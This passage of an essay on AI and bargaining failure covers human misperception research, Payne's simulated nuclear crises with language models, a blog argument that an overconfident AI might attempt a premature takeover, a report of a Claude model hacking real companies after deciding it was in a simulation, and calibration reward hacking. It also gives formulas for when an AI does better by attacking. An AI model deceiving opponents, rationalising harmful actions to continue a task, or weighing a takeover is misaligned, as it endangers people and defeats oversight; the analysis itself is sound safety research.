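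Goldstein admits that two sides can find it hard to estimate their chances without disagreeing about them. If people and the AI are equally unsure and each side puts its chance of victory at 50%, they can settle. But he also argues that they might disagree, because they may analyse the same data differently and because many people may refuse to believe that an AI could be anything but a docile servant. Such people would in effect put their own chance of victory at 100%. In the $100 example, they would demand at least $90, and the AI would settle only if it put its own chance at 20% or less.

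Goldstein presents both sides as generally rational, but these last two reasons don't fit that description. By Fearon's strict standard, agents that draw different conclusions from the same data are not fully rational, and neither are people who dismiss an opponent without examining it. Goldstein's argument for expecting disagreement therefore relies partly on bias, and the bias he describes most clearly is human. Even if an AI were perfectly calibrated and gave itself an even chance of winning, people who were certain of victory would not offer it a settlement it could accept.

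## Misreading an opponent's intentions, resolve and sense of fairness

Two sides that agree about who would win a war can still fight one, because each also has to judge what the other wants, what it will do next and which terms it would accept. An error in any of these judgments can lead them to fight over a dispute they could have settled.

### How two defensive countries can frighten each other into war

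In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis described how countries that only want to be safe can come to see each other as aggressors. Weapons that protect one country often threaten its neighbour. The first country's leaders know they mean no harm and tend to assume the neighbour knows it too, so when the neighbour arms in response, they can see no innocent reason for it. Jervis also argued that people see other governments' behaviour as more planned and coordinated than it is, and so underestimate the role of accidents.

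Suppose a radar fault in country A shows aircraft that aren't there, and A moves missiles to its border with B. Until then, B thought there was a 10% chance that A was planning an attack. A would move missiles 90% of the time if it were planning an attack, and 45% of the time if it were only nervous. The move is twice as likely from an aggressor, so B should double the odds of an attack from 1:9 to 2:9, which is a probability of 18%. But B's leaders know that they aren't threatening anyone, so they think a peaceful A would have almost no reason to move missiles. If they put that chance at 5% instead of 45%, the odds rise to 2:1, or 67%.

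B calls up its reserves. A's leaders know their missiles were a precaution and assume B could see this, so they make the same mistake about the reserves. Their estimate that B will attack rises from 10% to 67%, and they put bombers on alert. B multiplies its odds by 18 again and is now 97% sure that A will attack. If B would strike first at anything above 90%, it now starts the war. Without the mistake, B would have been at most 31% sure, and probably less, because even a peaceful country is likely to put its bombers on alert when its neighbour calls up reserves.

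B followed the rules of probability but misjudged one input, the chance that a peaceful A would move missiles, because B didn't see how threatening it looked to A. An AI that calculates well could still make this mistake. A general instruction to be less suspicious would not solve the problem, since some opponents really are planning to attack. Jervis also recognised the opposite danger, in which a government treats an aggressor as merely frightened and encourages it by making concessions.

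### Expecting the opponent to think alike

B's leaders also assumed that A would see the situation as they did. Psychologists call this projection, which means attributing one's own thoughts or motives to others. It is a reasonable starting point because, as the psychologist Robyn Dawes pointed out in 1989, a person's own choice is evidence about what similar people will choose, and it may be the only evidence she has.

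The error is to give that evidence too much weight once better evidence is available. Suppose an agent would back down if threatened, and initially considers every possible rate of backing down among similar agents equally likely. Counting itself as one observation, it should expect another agent to back down two-thirds of the time. It then sees similar agents threatened ten times, and they back down twice. From those ten cases alone, it would estimate the chance of backing down at 3/12, or 25%. Including its own inclination raises the estimate only to 4/13, or 31%. If it still expects its opponent to back down two-thirds of the time, it is projecting its own inclination onto the opponent.

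Projection should be fairly accurate between copies of one AI model, and least accurate between a person and an AI or between systems with different training. But accurate expectations don't guarantee peace, since two copies of an aggressive system could each correctly expect the other to escalate.

### Why both sides find their own terms fair

In a 1979 experiment, the psychologists David Messick and Keith Sentis asked what a person should earn for ten hours' work if somebody else had earned $25 for seven. Participants told they had worked the ten hours said $35.24 on average, while those told they had worked the seven said $30.29. The first figure is close to equal hourly pay, which would be $35.71, and the second is about halfway between that and equal total pay, which would be $25. Both answers are defensible, so neither group had an obvious reason to suspect itself of bias.

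*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments on how this bias affects negotiations. Pairs of participants bargained over a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist claimed $100,000 from a driver. Both read the same case file and knew that a judge's award would apply if they failed to settle. On average, plaintiffs predicted an award almost twice as high as defendants did.

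In one experiment, 28% of pairs failed to settle when participants learned which side they were on before reading the file, compared with 6% when they learned it afterward. Both groups had the same information and interests by the time they bargained, so the bias seems to arise mainly while people take in the evidence. This agrees with the psychologist Philip Tetlock's experiments, discussed in Kunda's review, in which telling people they would have to justify their judgment reduced bias only if they were told before they saw the evidence.

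Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested a remedy on 98 business students by asking half the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before bargaining. Only 4% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others, and the average gap between the two sides' predictions fell from $21,783 to $4,676. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had not helped. They expected their opponent to show it but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

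Optimism about the judge doesn't fully explain the failures to settle. Each side paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes of delay, so running out of time cost a pair at least $50,000. The pairs that failed disagreed about the award by $41,800 on average. A pair with that gap still had a bargaining range at the start, because the fees it could save exceeded the disagreement.

One possible explanation is that each side misread the other's offers. A plaintiff who thinks any honest reader of the file would award $40,000 may take an offer of $20,000 as a bluff and wait for a better one. If the defendant sincerely thinks $20,000 is fair, both will wait while their legal fees grow. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) studied such delays in a bargaining task where failure to agree led to a strike that cost both sides money.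 There too, negotiators' judgments of a fair outcome favoured their own side.

Experience may not correct the tendency to judge fairness in one's own favor. A lawyer who keeps losing can blame unfair judges. Stark and Milyavsky, who studied 468 American law students, report that earlier research found this bias in lawyers as well as students.

Like the more biased participants, an AI negotiator usually receives its role before it reads any documents, because the role is in its instructions. An experimenter could put the role after the case file instead. A standard language model represents each word using only the text before it, so a role stated at the end cannot affect how the model represents the file. It can still affect which passages the model uses later. If the model's estimate of a fair settlement favoured its own side only when the role came first, its bias would closely resemble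 the human one.

### Do most biases favour hawks?

In *Why Hawks Win* (2007), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon listed the biases psychologists had found and concluded that all of them favoured hawks, the advisers who prefer force to concessions. Overconfidence makes a war look winnable. People also tend to attribute an opponent's behaviour to character and overlook circumstances, which makes a defensive move look hostile. And they value an offer less because the other side made it. In one study, Jewish Israelis rated an Israeli peace proposal lower when told it came from the Palestinians.

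An aversion to losses can also prolong a war. Kahneman and Renshon describe a choice between a certain loss of $890 and a gamble with a 90% chance of losing $1,000 and a 10% chance of losing nothing. Most people choose the gamble, although its average loss is $900. A leader who is losing a war may likewise keep fighting to avoid accepting a certain loss.

Kahneman and Renshon acknowledge that hawks are sometimes right, because some opponents really are hostile. A more serious objection is that the result depends on which biases they list. People tend to prefer the status quo, and they tend to prefer harm caused by inaction to harm caused by action. Both tendencies should make a leader reluctant to start a war. Loss aversion can favor either war or peace, since a leader at peace has a great deal to lose by attacking. Wishful thinking can also make an aggressor look harmless. And counting biases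 doesn't measure their strength, so a few strong dovish biases could outweigh many weak hawkish ones.

Applying the claim to AI is harder still, because models don't have the same biases as people. The chatbots that Cheung and colleagues tested preferred inaction more strongly than people did, and Kraishan's models, on average, gave losses less weight than equal gains, the opposite of the usual human bias.

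### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most detailed test of how language models read an opponent. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns, and twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

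On every turn, each model first assessed the situation, its own judgment and its opponent's. It then forecast the opponent's next action and rated its confidence as high, medium or low. Finally, it announced an intended action, which Payne calls a signal, and privately chose an action that could differ from the signal. Both models acted at the same time. They could see each other's signals and actions from the previous five turns, and a longer-running record of serious deceptions.

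The models could choose from 30 actions. They saw only descriptions, but each action had a hidden score, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for an all-out nuclear attack. Returning all forces to their positions before the crisis scored 0, and a limited nuclear strike scored 450. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory, and a lead of 5 points won the game. Any action scoring 125 or above also had a 5 to 15% chance of accidentally escalating by one to three steps. Only the side that took the action knew when this had happened.

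The wins in the table exclude games between copies. A positive number in the fourth column means that opponents went further than the model had forecast.

| Model | Open-ended wins | Deadline wins | Average underestimate of opponent | Average size of forecasting error | Actions that matched signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | −6 | 85 | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | +43 | 97 | 75% |
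| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | −55 | 149 | 50% |

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under a deadline. It reached 450 or higher in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its deadline games, counting games against itself. That difference is unlikely to be chance. The change in its wins is less certain, because six wins spread at random over its twelve games against other models would split this unevenly about 6% of the time. Payne notes that the deadlines came with different crisis stories, so the deadline may not be the only cause.

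### Forecasts that were too peaceful

Payne describes GPT-5.2's average underestimate of 43 points as an optimism bias in open-ended games, but the table reporting the figure covers the whole tournament. In 11% of GPT-5.2's forecasts, the opponent went at least 200 points further than predicted, and these errors account for at least 22 of the 43 points.

Accidents, which affected 46 of the 658 moves (7%), explain a little of GPT-5.2's underestimate of its opponents' aggression. If each accident added 150 points on average, accidents would make opponents' moves about 10 points more aggressive than intended, averaged over all moves. But Claude and Gemini faced accidents too, and neither underestimated its opponents on average, so GPT-5.2 probably had its own tendency to predict restraint.

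This looks like human wishful thinking, and Payne compares it to the miscalculations before the First World War, but the forecasts don't show that a wish caused them. GPT-5.2 also showed restraint in the open-ended games, so it may have been projecting its own restraint onto its opponents. Payne suspects that training on human ratings taught the model to avoid escalation, but he can't confirm this without access to the training. A model trained that way might expect restraint from everyone. Asking GPT-5.2 to forecast games between other models would help separate these explanations, because it would have no stake in the outcome and no move of its own to project. If it still predicted too little aggression, a general belief about how leaders behave would be the more likely cause.

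An agent that expects too much restraint makes a dovish error. Gemini made the opposite error, overestimating its opponents by 55 points on average. Two models in the same game can therefore misread their opponents in opposite directions, which is another reason not to assume that AI systems' biases will all favour hawks.

### Warnings that didn't change the forecast

Several forecasts of restraint failed just before a deadline. In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was close to victory on turn 11. It wrote that desperation might overcome GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, but forecast only a nuclear demonstration, which scores 250. GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy major cities, which scores 850, and won.

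Gemini made a similar mistake in a game where both sides feared a first strike. It noted that GPT-5.2's many false alarms might be hiding preparations for a real attack, but then forecast another threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, which an accident turned into an all-out attack. In another game, Gemini forecast a conventional offensive, but GPT-5.2 chose multiple nuclear strikes, and an accident again turned them into an all-out attack. GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose an all-out attack, so no forecaster could have foreseen those exact outcomes, but both of Gemini's forecasts would have been far too low even without the accidents.

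Payne concludes that the models saw the danger but couldn't use the warning in their forecasts. The format of the forecasts may partly explain this, because each model had to name a single action. If Gemini gave a threat a 60% chance and an attack 40%, it would be right to name the threat as the most likely action and still warn about an attack. Asking for a probability for each action would show how likely Gemini thought the attack was, which a rating of high, medium or low confidence can't do.

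The format can't be the whole explanation, however, because Gemini also planned its own actions on the assumption that GPT-5.2 was bluffing. It had reason to, since GPT-5.2 made 241 conditional threats during the tournament, compared with Claude's 34, and often did less than it had threatened. But past restraint is a poor guide near a deadline, when the losing side has little left to protect and no later turn in which to recover. People make this kind of mistake too, when they expect a pattern to continue after the reasons for it have gone.

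The scenario instructions probably contributed to GPT-5.2's change. According to the instructions for the first-strike game, destruction was certain unless the model acted pre-emptively. In the regime-survival game, leaders had to consider all options despite the taboo on nuclear weapons. A model could become more aggressive by following these instructions, even if it had no general tendency to panic under time pressure.

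### Projection and accidents in the games

GPT-5.2 described Claude's repeated escalation beyond its signals as "poor self-calibration". The pattern was probably deliberate. Claude's low-level actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but at the middle levels it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Payne calls GPT-5.2's remark pure projection, because GPT-5.2 valued consistency and assumed that Claude was trying and failing to be consistent.

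That is weak evidence of projection. Each model's instructions included a question about how well its opponent understood its own abilities, which invited an answer about calibration. In another assessment, GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude would skip steps "when it suits them", which suggests that it treated the behaviour as something that could be deliberate. The models also wrote about 780,000 words in total, enough to supply a few quotations for almost any pattern. A better test would check whether GPT-5.2's forecasts rose and fell with its own planned actions after accounting for its opponent's recent actions.

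The models' response to accidents looks more like the error that Jervis described. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent had a consistent bias towards escalation. Gemini also took unintended escalation as proof of Claude's character.

Blaming the opponent would have been reasonable if accidents had been rare compared with deliberate deception. Payne's percentages imply that the models went at least 50 points beyond their signals in about 105 moves. If those include moves raised by accidents, as the published examples suggest, the 46 accidents could explain up to 44% of them. A model that had already had an accident should therefore have seriously considered that its opponent might have had one too.

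The models also never told their opponents about an accident, although they were reminded that they could. In one note, Claude even proposed using an accident as cover for a deliberate escalation. An opponent had no way to check an excuse, and would have been easy to exploit if it believed every one. A real crisis could allow better evidence, such as an inspection of the faulty equipment or a visible withdrawal afterwards.

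### Why no model conceded

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model took, returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, made up 6.9% of the moves. Payne finds the lack of concessions puzzling and suggests that training might prevent models from learning to surrender, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

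The instructions had told them much the same thing. In the scenario about alliances, backing down would cause allies to defect. One leader worried about looking weak, and the other had staked his reputation on challenging the existing order. A model that played either role well would be reluctant to concede.

The rules also made concessions nearly useless. Every gain in territory for one side was an equal loss for the other, and no rule let the two sides end the game with a settlement both preferred to fighting, so the game had no bargaining range in the bargaining model's sense. A person playing to win might not have conceded either, but Payne did not run the game with people. The absence of concessions is therefore weak evidence about what these models would do in a dispute where a concession could bring peace. An experimenter could test this by adding a negotiated settlement to the rules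 and removing the language about weakness from the roles.

Texts about nuclear strategy probably affected how the models played. The models wrote about escalation ladders and the advantages of seeming irrational, both familiar ideas from Cold War writing, and the two countries were based on the United States and the Soviet Union of about 1960. Payne suggests that the models may have learned from this literature to treat small nuclear weapons as usable. However, neither the texts nor the instructions forced them to escalate. When GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns in the alliance scenario, neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. In a different scenario, Claude used nuclear weapons by turn 4 against its own copy.

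### The same question asked one decision at a time

Models look much less willing to use nuclear weapons when they give advice on a single decision. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, published in August, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) had experts in international relations write 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, answered every version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose whether to recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

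Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of these responses. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22% depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation 58% of the time, more than any other model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

By contrast, 95% of Payne's games reached what he counts as nuclear use. Much of this difference comes from how the two studies count. A game gives two players many chances to escalate, and one such move puts it in the 95%. Leaving out final turns, only 28 of Payne's 616 moves, or 4.5%, reached a score of 450. Some of those were threats, because threatening to destroy cities scores higher than a limited strike. Including final turns would raise the rate, since several games ended with a nuclear move, but the models still did not choose nuclear weapons on most turns. The two studies therefore disagree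 less than they appear to from their headline figures.

The remaining difference could come from Payne's roles, his rules or the repeated contact between opponents. Jensen and colleagues tested one kind of pressure by adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised a strategic nuclear strike as an option. This increased the rate of nuclear threats and nuclear use by 4.2 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 8.3 for DeepSeek and 4.1 for GLM, with no significant increase for the other five models. The effect on GPT-5.2 was much smaller than the effect Payne's full deadline scenarios seem to have had.

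The country that a model was advising mattered more. Across all models, the rate of nuclear threats and use was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States in otherwise identical scenarios. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. In a sample of written answers they examined, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But a model that gives North Korea more aggressive advice might also expect more aggression from North Korea when advising its opponent. It could then mistake a defensive North Korean move for the start of an attack. The benchmark doesn't test this, because models are asked what a country should do, not what its opponent will do.

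In the benchmark, all five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Payne's pairs of models played each scenario only once, so another run of the same crisis might have ended quite differently.

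## The risk that an overconfident AI attacks first

When several AI systems can each start a war, the risk depends more on the system with the worst judgment than on their average judgment. Bayesian Investor's *Will an overconfident AGI mistakenly expect to conquer the world* (2023), a short blog post, argues that some general AI will wrongly believe it can take over the world before any AI can. If so, the first attempt would probably fail.

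### The argument and its premises

The post assumes that AI advances at most five times as fast as it did over the previous decade, so no system suddenly gets far ahead of the rest. Several developers would then have advanced systems at the same time. These systems would vary at least as much as those of 2023, and some would judge their own abilities more accurately than others would. This part of the argument is fairly safe, since current models already differ in how much they overestimate their abilities.

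The next premise is that war gives an AI little feedback to learn from. The post compares an early general AI to a child with an IQ of 200 and unusual access to resources. Such an AI might outdo the US government at swaying public opinion, because it could try things and see what worked. Winning a war depends on ideas about cause and effect that are hard to test beforehand, so the AI might rely on indirect evidence. For example, it might read predictions that a superintelligence could easily build molecular machines and assume they apply to it. It could then conclude that it no longer needed human workers to supply its electricity and computer chips, and discover its mistake only after attacking them.

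The argument also assumes that at least one overconfident AI wants to control the world and is about as willing to take risks as people are. Overconfidence doesn't make an AI want control, and an AI that greatly overrated its military strength but had no interest in conquest would never act on the error. The assumptions about goals are the weakest part of the argument because the post calls them mildly pessimistic but doesn't defend them.

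The author guessed, without calculating it, that something like this has a better than 10% chance of happening if the assumptions about the speed of progress and the number of competing AIs hold.

### Why the number of agents matters

Suppose each agent independently has a 2% chance of gravely overestimating its prospects. The chance that at least one of N agents makes this mistake is

1 − 0.98^N

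which is about 10% for 5 agents and 87% for 100. Even among the 100, about 98 would judge their prospects reasonably well, but they would stay at peace while the others attacked. The first attack would therefore reveal very little about how well a typical AI judges its chances.

Selection also affects when the first attack comes. Suppose a group of agents all gain strength at the same pace, and each attacks as soon as it thinks it can win. Their estimates of when they can win are right on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of one year. The earliest of 5 agents will attack about 1.2 years too soon on average, and the earliest of 100 about 2.5 years too soon. So the first attack can be premature even if the agents aren't overconfident as a group. This is the optimizer's curse again, with selection among agents instead of plans.

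However, an attack that comes slightly too soon might still succeed. If progress is gradual, an AI that slightly overestimates its strength will attack when it is nearly strong enough. The post's conclusion that the first attempt will fail therefore holds only if the AI's error is large compared with the strength it gains while it waits.

### What shared training changes

Different AI systems tend to make the same mistakes, because developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods and may give them the same blind spots. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a flaw that misleads every agent, and each agent also has a separate 1% chance of making its own grave error. Each agent's total risk is still about 2%, but the chance that at least one of them errs is lower than if all their errors were independent.

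| Source of each agent's 2% risk | At least one of 5 errs | At least one of 100 errs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate errors | 10% | 87% |
| Half separate, half shared | 6% | 64% |
| One shared flaw | 2% | 2% |

Shared errors make an attack less likely but potentially much larger. In every row of the table, about two of the 100 agents err on average. If the errors are separate, people will usually face a few misguided attackers and have many accurate AIs to help stop them. If all the risk comes from one shared flaw, there is a 98% chance that no agent errs and a 2% chance that all 100 do, which would leave no accurate AI to warn people.

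Real systems probably fall between these extremes. The three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested were usually wrong together, but even copies of a single model can disagree. The number of independent chances for error would therefore be higher than the number of models but lower than the number of copies.

### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859, the landowner Thomas Austin released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia, expecting them to do little harm. Many others could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate a general problem. When any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on its own judgment, somebody will take harmful steps too often, even if all of them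 want what is best for the group.

Their formula is the same as for overconfident agents, with p in place of 2%. If a step's true value is −1 and the errors in agents' estimates have a standard deviation of 1, a single agent will wrongly approve the step about 16% of the time, and at least one of four agents will approve it about half the time. A larger group's average estimate is more accurate, but its highest estimate is further from the truth, and the agent with the highest estimate is the one that acts.

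Bostrom and colleagues propose that such agents pool their information, take a vote, or each demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of their model, two agents do best if each acts only when its estimate of the action's value is above 0.54. With four agents, the threshold rises to 1. These remedies assume that the agents share a goal, and an AI that wants sole control of the world has no reason to respect a vote against its attack.

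An AI considering an attack has a selfish reason to ask why none of its rivals has attacked, since their restraint can be evidence that an attack would fail. Suppose the AI initially thinks there is a 50% chance that victory is possible. If it is possible, each of four similar rivals had a 60% chance of noticing and attacking by now. If it isn't, each had a 2% chance of attacking by mistake. If the rivals decide independently and none has attacked, the odds that victory is possible fall to (0.4/0.98)^4, or about 0.028, which is a probability of 2.7%. If the rivals are copies that always reach the same conclusion, their restraint counts only once, and the probability falls to 29%. An overconfident AI could dismiss this evidence by assuming that its rivals are too stupid to see the opportunity. The inference also fails if the rivals don't want to attack.

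*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, defends acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour conformity, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. One AI might similarly do a lot of good by exposing another's plan. One dissenter can also block a plan that needs everyone's help. If an AI could attack only with a partner that had made the same mistake, the chance of an attack would fall from 10% to 0.4% among 5 agents with independent errors, but it would still be about 60% among 100.

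### Attacking at low odds without overconfidence

An agent can also attack with little hope of winning because it expects to do even worse by waiting. Let p be its chance of winning, and q the chance that a hostile rival will take over if it waits. Victory is worth 1 to the agent, a peaceful future is worth b, and a failed attack or a rival's takeover is worth 0. The agent does better by attacking when

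p > (1 − q) × b

If peace is worth half as much as victory and no rival is a threat, the agent needs a better than 50% chance of winning to justify an attack. If it thinks a rival has an 80% chance of taking over, it needs only a better than 10% chance. It would then attack with a 15% chance of winning, knowing that it would probably lose.

People watching the attack fail could easily mistake this agent for an overconfident one that put its chance at 60%. Correcting the estimate would stop the overconfident agent from attacking, but not the frightened one, which already knows the odds. The frightened agent needs protection from its rivals or a credible promise of a share in the future, which makes its situation similar to the commitment problems that Fearon described. It may also have misread its rivals, as the two countries with the radar fault did, and attacked to prevent a takeover that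 nobody was planning.

Fear and overconfidence can also combine. Bayesian Investor accepts that an AI would become better calibrated than people if it took enough time to mature, but argues that competition might push it to act too soon. An AI that acts sooner has less time to check whether its plan would work.

### Objections to the argument

One reader of the post replied that training and markets would weed out badly calibrated AIs, for example because they would lose money on the stock market. Such selection would probably remove many of them. If it reduced each agent's chance of a grave error from 2% to 0.2%, the chance that at least one of 100 agents made such an error would fall from 87% to 18%. But trading tests an AI's predictions about prices, and the post already expects AIs to be well calibrated about things they can easily test. An AI could predict share prices very well and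 still misjudge how people would react to an attack. Competition can also favour overconfident agents, as it does in Johnson and Fowler's model.

The same reader found it hard to believe that an AI could be so intelligent and so wrong. The author had pointed out that skill and calibration are not closely correlated in people, and the evidence from current models is mixed. The objection is convincing for large errors, such as an AI putting its chance of success at 90% when it is really 1%. It is less convincing for smaller errors, which may be enough to cause an attack. An AI that attacks whenever it thinks its chance is above 50% only has to mistake a 40% chance for 55%.

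*The bullseye framework*, an essay arguing against AI doom, claims that most general AIs will be fallible and beatable. That makes a successful takeover less likely, but it doesn't rule out a failed attempt. If most AIs would lose a war with people, the AIs that start one will tend to be those that don't realise they would lose.

An AI might also wait until it is stronger. If it has a 30% chance of winning now and expects a 60% chance next year, waiting is better unless it thinks the chance of being stopped before then is more than 50%. Waiting is less attractive if developers often replace their models, because an old model may not be running next year and its successor may have different goals.

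Another reader suggested that early AIs might hold back from attacking because of a bargain made without any communication, in which a later AI strong enough to win would reward them by promoting some of their goals. Each would have to predict how the other reasons, and the early AI would have to trust a successor it could not hold to the deal. The author expected AIs to learn this kind of cooperation after they learn good calibration, and therefore too late to prevent a premature attack.

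### Mistaking a real target for a simulation

In 2026, several AI agents broke into real organisations' computers during tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to find a secret on a fictional company's network. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, considered publishing a booby-trapped package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. It recognised that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then decided that it was in a simulation because the computers' date was 2026 and it didn't recognise the authorities vouching for the security of its connections. The date was correct and the authorities were genuine. The model published the package, which ran on 15 real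 systems, and used stolen credentials to get into a security company's systems.

Anthropic at first attributed the attack to a false belief, but in September it concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing its task. When researchers showed individual pieces of the evidence to other copies of Mythos 5 without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. This comparison may exaggerate the bias, because the earlier context presumably included the assurance that there was no internet access, a legitimate reason to expect a simulation. But in reruns of the incident, the model kept attacking even after researchers had made it clearer that the environment was real. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, so its belief in the simulation may have been partly an excuse to continue.

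Interpreting evidence to justify what one is already doing resembles human motivated reasoning, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* used that term in August. However, Anthropic's published findings don't link the error to biases copied from people. In *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals* (2026), Hua suspects that models adopt whatever beliefs let them appear to succeed at a task. Anthropic looked for a cause in its training and found no single one. The biased reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning but didn't become more common as training continued, so there is no clear sign that the rewards taught it.

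Mythos 5 misjudged whether its target was real, not whether it could win a war. Anthropic found no sign that it had any goal beyond the exercise, so the case is an example of drastic action based on a convenient conclusion rather than an attempt to take power. Chance can also greatly affect what a model does. Another of the models broke into a company's systems and stopped when it realised they were real, but when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack.

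### How a failed takeover could end

Bayesian Investor imagines that an AI's attack could fail because people shut the AI down, or because it couldn't maintain the technology it runs on. In the mildest case, the failed attack would serve as a warning. It could also set progress back by a century, or kill so many people that another species of primate eventually built the next general AI. In the worst case, it would leave the Earth lifeless. The damage depends on what the AI can destroy, which may be far more than it can control. For example, it might be able to wreck many power stations without being able to run one.

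A failed attack is also useful as a warning only if people notice it and understand what went wrong. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed the intrusions. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried out a fourth attack in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, that model tried eight times to quit the exercise before it attacked an outsider's machine. When Anthropic questioned the model later, it never suggested that the machine might belong to somebody unconnected with the test.

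A failed takeover could make another attack more likely, even if people took it as a clear warning. If they responded by planning to restrict every advanced AI, an AI that wanted power would expect its chances of gaining it to get worse. It might then attack before the restrictions took effect, even if it judged its odds correctly.

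## Whether to remove human biases, keep them or add them

The most direct way to prevent an ill-judged attack is to train an AI to estimate its chances of success more accurately. The usual training for reasoning models does little to teach this. Developers typically reward only correct answers, so guessing carries no penalty, and a wrong answer stated with 99% confidence gets the same reward as one stated with doubt.

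### Training for calibration

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a penalty. The rule is proper if an agent gets the lowest average penalty by stating the true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score, (q − result)², which Xuan and colleagues subtracted in one of their rewards. If the agent states a confidence of q and really succeeds with probability p, its average penalty is

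p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The agent can't avoid the p(1 − p) part by changing what it says, but it can reduce the (q − p)² part to zero by being honest. So an agent that was right 70% of the time lost 0.21 by saying 70% but 0.25 by saying 90%, because the overstatement added 0.2² = 0.04. Squaring makes the extra penalty much larger for large errors than for small ones. Overstating the chance by 5 points adds only 0.0025.

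In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions with the same reward (one point for a correct answer, minus the Brier score) and tested it on six other sets of questions. The training questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and often a relevant paragraph is missing. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

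| Training | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

About half the original error remained on new tasks. Damani and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the model may still give high confidence to several contradictory answers. That is much like mutual optimism inside a single model, since the probabilities it assigns add up to more than 100%. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the model trained only for correctness to analyse its own uncertainty reduced its error on the trained task from 37 points to just 34.

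The reward has to be designed carefully, because the unavoidable part of the penalty, p(1 − p), also disappears when p is 0. An agent can therefore achieve perfect calibration by giving answers it knows are wrong and stating no confidence in them. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a small Qwen model on the Brier score alone, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. Adding a point for each correct answer solves this in theory, because an honest agent then earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, which rises with p. Doubling the weight of the Brier penalty brings the problem back. The agent now earns

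p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

This is negative whenever p is below one half, so the agent does better by deliberately failing at anything it would probably get wrong. With that weighting, accuracy on the hard questions in one set was 9.6%, compared with 21.0% for a model that Tan and colleagues rewarded only for correctness.

Even the equal weighting can lower accuracy in practice. When Xuan and colleagues used it to train their smallest search agent, its accuracy on one set of questions was 22%, against 43% with an ordinary reward. They point out that a correct answer with zero confidence scores no higher than a wrong answer with zero confidence, so once a model has learned to report zero confidence in every answer, the reward does little to encourage correct ones. Their alternative gives every correct answer at least 1 point and every wrong answer at most 0. Accuracy with this reward was 45.5%,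 but the calibration error was larger.

Developers could also correct a bias by changing the model's internal activity, as Huang and colleagues did, but they would probably have to start again with each new model. The activity patterns that marked a bias in Llama and in Qwen had almost nothing in common, with an average similarity of 0.01 on a scale where 1 means identical.

### Simple interventions against escalation

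A cheaper approach is to change how people use the model instead of changing the model itself. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) tested two things that users without technical training can change: the model's temperature, which controls how often it picks less likely words, and its instructions.

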